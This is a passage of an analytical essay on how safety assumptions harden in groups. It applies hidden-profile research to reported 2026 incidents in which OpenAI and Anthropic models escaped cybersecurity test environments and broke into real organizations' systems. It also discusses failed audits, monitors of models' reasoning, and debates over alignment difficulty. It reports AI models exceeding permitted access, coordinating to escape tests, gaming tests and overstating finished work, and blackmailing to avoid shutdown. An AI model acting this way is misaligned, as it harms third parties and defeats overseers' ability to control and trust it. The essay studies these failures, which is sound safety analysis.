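The calculation assumes that no member is afraid to speak and that each treats both kinds of fact the same way. The group still hears the common fact more than twice as often.

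### How well the finding has held up

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their result as showing that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups also discussed much more common information than unique information. If "eight times" refers to odds, and fully informed groups succeed 83 per cent of the time, groups with a hidden profile would succeed about 38 per cent of the time, which is better than in the original experiment but still poor.

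The problem also occurs among physicians. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases. The physicians were more likely to bring up information that all of them had, and brought it up earlier, than other information. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the inferior option even though their members had the same goals and received financial incentives.

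Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member knew.

Engineers might do better than these groups because many of their questions have answers that someone can check. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* reports an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery after they were told either that the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit or that it was not. Groups that thought they could solve the case identified the right suspect more often. A team may therefore share more information about a roof's load limit if it regards the limit as something to find out rather than as a matter of judgment.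 But once the team thinks it knows the limit, it has no reason to keep treating it as a problem to solve.

Disagreement at the outset may also help, but the evidence is mixed. Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to uncover A's merits, but these groups did no better than the rest. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three, each choosing among four job candidates. They found that groups did better when their members began with different preferences. Those members genuinely disagreed, unlike an appointed devil's advocate, who is assigned to object.

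Researchers have recently tried the design on groups of language models, AI systems that produce text. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found consistent failures in their first hidden-profile tasks and then built a set of 65 such tasks. Each model receives the common facts and a private clue, and the models must discuss the problem before they decide. *Consilience* (2026) says such groups reproduce many of the failures seen in people. Language models have no careers or friendships to protect, which suggests that a group can neglect private information even when its members don't fear giving offence. But the models learned from human writing, so they may be imitating human discussions.

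### Hardening without a silenced objector

A qualifier can easily become a fact that only one person knows. Six people on the factory roof project know the limit of 4 kilonewtons, but only the lead engineer remembers that nobody has surveyed the roof. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning each fact they know at a given meeting, the limit comes up at 47 per cent of meetings (1 − 0.9⁶) and the missing survey at 10 per cent. The lead engineer would explain the figure if anyone asked, but her colleagues do not ask because they do not know that there is anything to explain.

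Repeated meetings should help. If the missing survey has a 10 per cent chance of coming up at each meeting, it has a 65 per cent chance of coming up at least once in ten meetings (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This depends on the lead engineer continuing to attend and to think the survey worth mentioning. When she moves to another job, the chance falls to zero, but the limit still comes up. Hidden-profile experiments normally last one sitting, so they do not show how often groups recover such facts over months, or how often the person who knows them leaves first.

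Groupthink and hardening therefore call for different evidence. Janis explained decisions by particular groups under pressure, so an investigator can look for a meeting where someone kept quiet or gave way. An assumption can harden without such a meeting. For example, the latest foam loss was left out of Columbia's readiness review without anyone having to silence an objector, because the rules did not require anyone to discuss it.

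Both can also affect the same decision. Pressure may explain why Thiokol reversed its recommendation on the night before Challenger's launch, but its managers also relied on the backup O-ring. Belief in that backup had already persisted through three years of reviews after NASA officially gave it up.

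## Safety assumptions that failed at AI companies in 2026

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how much damage it could do as a hacker. Staff switch off the safeguards that apply to customers and ask the model to break into practice computers. This is safe only if those computers are cut off from the internet. Companies also run pre-release audits for misaligned behaviour and use the results to judge how far they can trust a model.

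In summer 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic also found that its audits had given no warning. Most of what is known comes from the companies, which had reputations to protect but still disclosed much that was unflattering.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

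In July 2026 the isolation around OpenAI's cybersecurity tests failed, and its models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they show what staff had noticed beforehand. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself.)

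| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said what the team concluded or whom it told |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and let testing resume on 7 July |
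| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as any customer might have, which suggests that nobody involved yet suspected OpenAI's own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also describes this contact. After another alert, OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

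OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have". OpenAI admitted only in the shorter account that staff had enough information to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes a stronger claim to the company than it made, since an earlier response might still have failed. The article also states that OpenAI "knew in late May", but OpenAI has confirmed only that one team there did.

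By 27 June, responders also knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realize that the board existed or that the agents' messages were important. As in the hidden-profile experiments, this could have happened without anyone suppressing the information.

The leaders treated the events of 5 July as a security incident, for which two days of repairs were a reasonable response. But repairing the service did not show why agents had been working together to escape their test. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which would have been the clearest evidence of what the agents were doing.

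OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so the decision of 27 June is hard to judge. If on-call staff saw dozens of similar alerts and nearly all were harmless, letting the test run may have been a sensible guess. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the company had three warnings about closely related behaviour, even if no one person had all three.

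### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest of these runs dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the access either. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

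Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the connection. In its instructions, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Like the figure in the roof team's table, the assumption was stated as fact, with no indication of whether anyone had checked it.

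In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The July review had covered only runs in which staff believed a model could have reached the internet, and they were wrong about one set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. This search was much wider, but its result depends on how well Claude recognizes misconduct by other Claude models.

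Sampling helps to explain the delay. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. With six bad runs among 141,006, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

A sample of 10,000 would raise the chance to about 36 per cent, provided the reviewer recognized the problem. Months of clean samples were therefore weak evidence that the environments were sealed. Trying the connection before each evaluation would have been a far better test and taken less work.

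### Audits that gave no warning

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and fifteen real systems installed and ran it.

Anthropic found that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they kept pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm. Its audits had found milder forms of both faults, which it had described in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, but the audits had underestimated how far a model would go. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

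All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls them a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four separate model failures. A supply-chain problem explains the open internet connection but not what the models did with it. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so better isolation would not have removed the fault in that case.

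Outsiders had questioned the audits before any of this became public. In March, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model might have noticed it was being tested, which could make the results less reliable.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody at METR or Anthropic knew that an early version of the model had broken into real systems in January. METR's statement remained accurate because it was about public use. The episode still shows how an unnoticed incident can add to confidence, because the record looks the same as if nothing had happened.

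Anthropic also corrected its first explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

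In a July post, Anthropic gave as one reason for "cautious optimism" that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it recognized that its target was real. When researchers later replayed the episode from different points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic had treated a lucky escape as a sign of better behaviour, as participants in near-miss experiments often do. It found the mistake by running an experiment that could prove its interpretation wrong, and published the correction within six weeks.

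### The four signs in each case

The two assumptions differ a good deal in how many of the four signs of hardening they show:

| Sign | "Test environments are cut off" | "Audits would reveal serious misalignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | Anthropic's instructions stated it as fact | Not clearly; METR had published its doubts |
| Dependent work | Both companies ran models without their usual safeguards | Anthropic's risk assessments relied partly on audits |
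| Contrary data explained away | OpenAI repaired a service and resumed testing | Anthropic first blamed the test setup, then withdrew that reading |
| Shifted burden of proof | On 27 June OpenAI's test continued because staff saw no need to stop it | No published evidence |

Much of the record fits ordinary error. People misconfigure computers, and when two companies share a job, each can assume the other has checked it. This can happen without anyone holding a firm belief, and may not even involve an assumption that hardened. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published anything like the lead engineer's note about the roof survey, so perhaps nobody ever thought to verify the connection.

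OpenAI had better grounds for its original confidence because it had tested its environment. The agents defeated that environment through previously unknown software flaws, which even a sound test can miss. But the test result applied only to the kinds of attack people had thought to try, and models were becoming more capable.

Other parts of the record suggest that Anthropic looked hard for danger where it expected it, but that nobody was checking the belief that evaluations were low-risk. In the spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had tightened access across its systems. It later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence there. It explained that an exercise with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

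OpenAI had a similar gap. It already used monitors that read models' written reasoning, mostly on internal coding work, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. After staff saw agents on the internet in May, leaving the evaluations unmonitored became harder to justify. Even so, in the decision of 27 June, the on-call staff may have recognized a risk and accepted it rather than acted on a false belief.

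The case that trust in audits had become unquestioned is weaker. METR was free to publish its criticism, and Anthropic had reported the milder faults. Related safety work does show some signs of complacency. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", so the evidence did change its official position.

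### What the staff were thinking

OpenAI quoted many lines of its agents' written reasoning, including their doubts about whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face, but published nothing comparable from its employees. The technical report mentions the on-call decision of 27 June in one sentence, without explanation. By contrast, the Columbia inquiry printed the e-mails that staff wrote during the flight.

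Three missing facts would help most in determining whether belief in the isolation had become unquestioned: how the team that saw the internet access in May interpreted it, whether the on-call staff in June thought the agents were contained, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular ever asked who was responsible for checking the connection. As with the shuttle accidents, messages written at the time would be more reliable than answers given now.

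The silence is understandable. OpenAI investigated with the help of outside lawyers, and companies are careful about publishing employees' reasoning when others may sue. Anthropic wrote that it followed a "blameless postmortem culture", which makes people more willing to report mistakes but leaves outsiders with little sense of who believed what. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated the OpenAI case independently, but they studied how the models behaved.

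METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents could provide more information. The agreement, announced in September, gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It was to run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026.

METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic since October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.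 That assessment concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research and, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from the investigation of the incidents. If METR publishes its incident report on similar terms, readers may see its conclusions but not the messages they are based on.

### What the companies changed

Some of the new rules put the burden of proof back on whoever wants to continue. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Under that rule, an alert like the one on 27 June would probably have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed it as severe. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

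OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in evaluations and training that involve tools. The requirement covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. OpenAI is also adding independent barriers so that one failure does not let a model out, and is repeatedly testing those barriers with its own models. It also plans to measure misalignment in experimental models it never intends to release. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was one of these, so an audit just before release would have happened too late or not at all.

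Anthropic asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It now also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. The old wording became false as soon as somebody misconfigured a machine, but an instruction still applies. Anthropic is also making it harder for reviewers to dismiss warnings about training environments.

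Anthropic's audits now include situations like those in the incidents. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a test of whether the model will publish harmful software on public registries. On 24 November Anthropic released Siren, an evaluation that tests whether models use forbidden resources while doing routine tasks in deliberately weakened test environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent.

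The improvement is large, but the rates depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's earlier reconstruction of an incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, roughly three times its rate of misuse in Siren. The models in that reconstruction acted only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to real systems. Anyone who writes in a planning document that Mythos 5.2 stays within its limits at least 98 per cent of the time would need to name the test and add that the figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

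## What AI company staff believe about the difficulty of alignment

When Anthropic's audits were too optimistic, real incidents exposed the mistake within months. A mistaken belief about the difficulty of alignment could last much longer, because it concerns systems more capable than people, which nobody can test until they exist. AI companies still have to decide how much alignment research to do and how fast to develop new models, so they work from assumptions about how hard alignment will be. Anthropic and OpenAI published important assumptions of this kind in 2023, with clear qualifiers.

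### The assumptions of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic considered a wide range of scenarios plausible and did not say how likely each one was.

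Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought the work would make the most difference. It also resolved to keep acting as if a pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Bratman's builder follows a similar policy when he plans for the highest possible bills. But Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, years of well-behaved models would not be sufficient evidence against a pessimistic scenario.

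Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a plan to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. A new team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on aligning superintelligence. In a footnote, OpenAI listed some assumptions that could fail, including that models would be unable to detect and undermine their supervision during training.

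Jan Leike, who co-led the team, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he wanted to automate 99 or even 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research. Filan objected that a system able to do this would have to be creative, good at planning and very good at thinking about misalignment, which might already make it dangerous. He also asked what problems would be left for it to solve if OpenAI had already aligned it. Leike called the first point "an empirical question", because nobody could say in which order AI would acquire these skills. He expected people to give the system small, self-contained tasks that would not require long-term goals. He wanted much more confidence about superintelligence itself than a set of tests could provide.

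Researchers at both companies still expect AI to do much of the alignment research, but AI cannot yet do it alone. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that its agents had needed human help at least once on more than half of the tasks they successfully completed in four to eight hours. Its researchers hand over very little high-level planning to the agents.

### What has improved and what has not

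Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he was more optimistic than ever. A year earlier he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. At the time, companies were making much more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and some of the resulting models lied or cheated on tests.

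His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model sets up a scenario that might lead the model under test to misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was better aligned than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which was much better aligned than Opus 4 from May. Anthropic had also added some fairly simple training material to stop failures such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, and those failures fell to almost zero.

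Leike's colleagues examined whether models had behaved well only because they recognized the tests. They found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice it was being tested. The model then noticed less often and also behaved better, so awareness of the tests probably did not explain most of the progress. Because removing the dataset could have made the results worse, the improvement is a good reason for more confidence.

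Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" and says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models do. He says many current methods will no longer work in the same way once models do work that people cannot follow, and he calls this an unsolved problem. Eight months after his post, Anthropic admitted that its audits had not warned it of the misalignment in the 2026 incidents.

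His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for Anthropic's staff and published an adapted version in November 2025. He also thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but is very worried about later ones. He uses a scale on which aligning AI might be as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the Moon, or solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. In his view, the evidence has not ruled out a problem as hard as the Moon landing. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

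| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | What he wrote in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone makes a model misaligned | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, because much larger models have not shown the problem |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character that the model can imitate | 10–15% | Developers have met only cases that are easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, produces a system that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying; companies have done little training of this kind |

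Hubinger gave a lower figure only for the first source, where he had relevant evidence. Companies have hardly begun the training that might cause the third, so he can learn little about it from the good behaviour of current models.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty, cheating and vulnerability to deliberate attacks remain unsolved. He finds it encouraging that models do not seem to scheme or collude much, since developers can then use models to monitor one another. If models schemed or colluded more, even measuring alignment would become hard. His graphs are based on his impressions rather than data.

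In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He says OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the company's main way of checking its models is getting weaker. Staff read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

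### Can AI take over the hard part?

The four researchers disagree more about the automated researcher. Leike argues that his team only has to build a model that is as good as its members at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves, rather than align superintelligence directly. He reasons that they could check this because they would understand the model's work, and that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a system with human-level ability could too.

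Leike also reports that in 2025 his team made little progress in getting models to do better on hard tasks with no clear right answer, which include alignment research. He thinks researchers can work around this by giving models the parts of alignment research that have measurable results, or by having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

Hubinger calls the plan to automate alignment research "very good" but does not think it removes the need for people to work on the hard problems now, because those problems may arrive while the research still depends heavily on people. Aligning the automated researcher may also require solving some of them first, and a company in a race may not give that researcher enough time. Barak rejects the view that current alignment is "good enough" for AI to take over the research. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments,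 with AI as a helper, and points out that companies will keep using AI for riskier work in the meantime.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, but he warns that alignment may not progress fast enough compared with general intelligence. He is helping to carry out this plan, so in Cohen's terms he accepts the premise that it will work without fully believing it, as Bratman's soldier does when he plans for a day he may not survive.

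These researchers have kept the main qualifiers from 2023. Leike and Hubinger say that nobody has yet faced the hardest part of the problem, and Pachocki says that supervision may become less reliable. Their published work therefore doesn't show the first sign of an assumption hardening into a belief, which is the loss of a qualifier.

But the four senior people who chose to publish may not share their colleagues' views. There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of AI company staff on how hard they expect alignment to be. If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies to these companies, employees who build products on the models and never see the alignment data should be more confident than the researchers, but nobody has measured whether they are.

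Inside an AI company, a "10%" chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two employees could give that figure and mean different things, so a survey of staff should also ask what evidence would change their minds.

### Do staff overrate today's models?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks many people overrate how aligned current models are, "especially AI company employees". He made the claim in Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), adding in footnotes that he does not mean all employees and that it is hard to tell how many people hold this view.

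His evidence about the models comes mostly from his own work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He says they exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some computers, saw error messages and told him the job was done. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some very hard tasks.

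Greenblatt qualifies these observations. He often gives models unusually difficult work that is hard to check and lets them run for a long time by themselves, and he expects far fewer such problems in ordinary programming, where a person follows each step. In many of his examples, he can't fully separate bad motives from lack of skill. He also relies on reports from other people, especially people outside the companies, and neither he nor they are a random sample.

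He found that the models behaved much worse than he would have expected from Anthropic's system cards. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual use of the models and part to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measures and its staff's experience. Commercial incentives or other biases may explain the rest. If he is right about Anthropic's reliance on internal evidence, employees could honestly report what they see and still be wrong about how the models behave in other users' work.

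Greenblatt's claim about employees is less well supported than his claim about the models, because he gives examples of the models' behaviour but no count of what employees believe. The claim about employees also concerns current models, not the difficulty of alignment. Hubinger shows that someone can think well of today's models and still expect alignment to be a very hard problem later. Greenblatt calls current behaviour only "some evidence" about how alignment will go.

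Optimism has also grown outside the companies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at two AI safety organizations, left the field in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Neither was working for a large AI developer, so pressure from such an employer cannot explain why they changed their minds. But outsiders depend partly on the companies' reports, so their optimism is not fully independent of the companies' views.

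### How much several good audits prove

A run of good audits can make people too confident if they treat each one as new evidence. In an invented example, an engineer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. An audit has a 90 per cent chance of a good result if alignment is easy and a 60 per cent chance if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, one good result multiplies the odds that alignment is easy by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises her confidence that it is easy from 50 to 60 per cent.

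If four more audits also go well and she counts all five as independent, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which gives a confidence of about 88 per cent

Suppose, however, that all five audits use similar scenarios and the same model as judge. If the model under test can recognize one audit, it can probably recognize the others. In the extreme case where the later audits can only repeat the first result, she should remain 60 per cent confident. If each later audit instead multiplies the odds by 1.1, she should be about 69 per cent confident.

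The mistake also keeps confidence too high after bad news. Suppose a quite different test then goes badly, and a bad result has a 10 per cent chance if alignment is easy and a 40 per cent chance if it is hard. The engineer who counted five independent audits would still be about 65 per cent confident that alignment is easy. If she had counted them as one, she would be about 27 per cent confident.

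The 60 per cent figure may be too low. A company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes an audit will usually get a good result even if alignment is hard. Greenblatt raises the related worry that companies improve the limited measures they have. If a good result had an 85 per cent chance in the hard case, even five independent audits would raise the engineer's confidence only from 50 to about 57 per cent. And if alignment becomes hard only when models exceed human ability, as Hubinger fears, audits of weaker models may do almost nothing to distinguish the two cases.

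None of this proves that anyone at Anthropic made the engineer's mistake. Leike's team did more than add up good audits. It also changed the training and looked at whether the models recognized tests. A reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* raised the same problem about Leike's plan for automated research. Different groups of human scientists make different mistakes and criticize one another, but copies of one model would tend to share their mistakes. Agreement among a thousand copies might therefore be little stronger as evidence than the judgment of one.

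### The case that companies are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They compare the companies with the organizations behind Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX. In their view, AI companies now face four conditions that came before those disasters:

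- Production pressure. Companies and countries compete to be first, so whoever argues for caution has to win the argument.
- False assurance from earlier success. Each model released without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- Structural secrecy. Safety teams, product teams and leaders see different information, and a safety finding may never affect a decision.
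- Weak independent oversight. Companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety rules.

If staff take each release that passes without incident as a sign that alignment is manageable, they can grow more confident without anyone having tested a system more capable than people. This is plausible because participants in near-miss experiments often mistook luck for safety.

Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun" to show that this has happened, and that what they describe also fits organizations learning under difficult conditions. They chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them well, so they cannot say how often the same conditions end harmlessly. They also concede that people in AI safety are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they argue that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the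 same.

The argument is mostly about what companies do, which can gradually change without staff changing their beliefs. A manager may think alignment is extremely hard and still approve a release because a rival is about to launch. She has knowingly taken a risk, without any assumption becoming an unquestioned belief.

To tell whether a company is learning or normalizing risk, Barkett and colleagues propose studying how it revises its published safety policies. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen its limits on dangerous capabilities. If it is normalizing risk, its revisions should follow competitive events such as a rival's release, the rules should become more permissive over time, and clauses that let the company adjust to competitors should become more firmly established.

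Researchers could begin this work now, since the policies are public, but the results would need careful interpretation. A looser rule can be justified if tests show that a danger is smaller than people feared, and a rival's new model may provide new safety information as well as competitive pressure. Researchers would need to read the company's reasons for each change and, ideally, judge whether it made the policy looser or stricter before looking up what had happened that month.

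The small number of policy changes is another difficulty. Suppose a company loosened its policy eight times, and six of those changes came in the month after a rival's release. If such months made up half the period, six or more of the changes would fall in them by chance about 14 per cent of the time (37 ÷ 256). Data from several companies would help, but the companies respond to the same events, so their revisions would not be independent.

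Even a clear result would concern official policy rather than belief, since a company could loosen its rules after a rival's release while its researchers became more worried. To study beliefs, Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the accounts of people who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026, including Leike, who left OpenAI. He has publicly criticized OpenAI and has also made one of the best-argued cases for optimism from inside Anthropic.

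### Evidence against hardening

People at these companies disagree openly about alignment. Hubinger sent his warning to colleagues before publishing it, and thanked Leike among those who had discussed it with him. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. According to Gilbert's theory, a member who spoke like this in a group with a firm shared belief would normally expect a rebuke, but OpenAI has appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee.

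Many less prominent employees have spoken up too. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signatures on a public statement by employees of leading AI companies. By 28 July 2026 the statement had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The list does not show what each signatory thinks about the difficulty of alignment.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the summer's incidents, which is also evidence that its staff's confidence had not hardened into an unquestioned belief. If they had been unable to question it, they could have kept blaming the test environment and left the rating unchanged. However, the rating concerns the risk from models the company already has, and a one-step increase does not show how much anyone's view of the long-term problem changed.

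Publishing doubts does not guarantee cautious decisions, just as NASA's written warning about Challenger's backup O-ring did not. An AI company could publish essays describing alignment as unsolved and still plan its next three years as if a solution were coming. Barkett and colleagues add that safety commentary is part of some companies' commercial identity, so publishing doubts may do them little harm.

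Internal plans would be better evidence than essays because they could show what a company intends to do if its automated researcher proves untrustworthy, and who would have the authority to stop the work. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed". That is a fallback of sorts, but outsiders cannot check it unless the company says what would trigger it.

### Who joins and who leaves

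The average opinion in a company can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 researchers think alignment is very hard and 50 think it is manageable. If 20 of the worried researchers leave and the company replaces them with people who think alignment is manageable, the worried share falls from 50 to 30 per cent. An outsider might mistake this turnover for growing complacency.

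Job advertisements can influence what AI company staff believe about the difficulty of alignment. In a 2023 announcement, OpenAI called aligning superintelligence "a tractable machine learning problem" and invited successful researchers from other areas to join its effort. Leike told Filan that he particularly wanted people who had done little alignment work. This was reasonable because the field was small and needed their skills. But such an appeal probably attracts more people who think the problem is tractable than people who think companies should stop.

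Departures can shift opinion among the remaining staff in either direction. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and departures like his make a company more optimistic on average. Garriga-Alonso left alignment research because he thought existing methods would be enough, and departures like that leave alignment teams with a larger share of worried people.

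Selection could therefore explain some of the difference Greenblatt sees between employees and outsiders. A company could test this by asking employees for their estimates in their first week, every six months after that, and when they leave. If new employees already expected alignment to be manageable, hiring would explain their optimism. If they became more confident after joining, the company would still have to check what evidence they had seen, because they might have learned something outsiders did not know.

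### Critics can drift too

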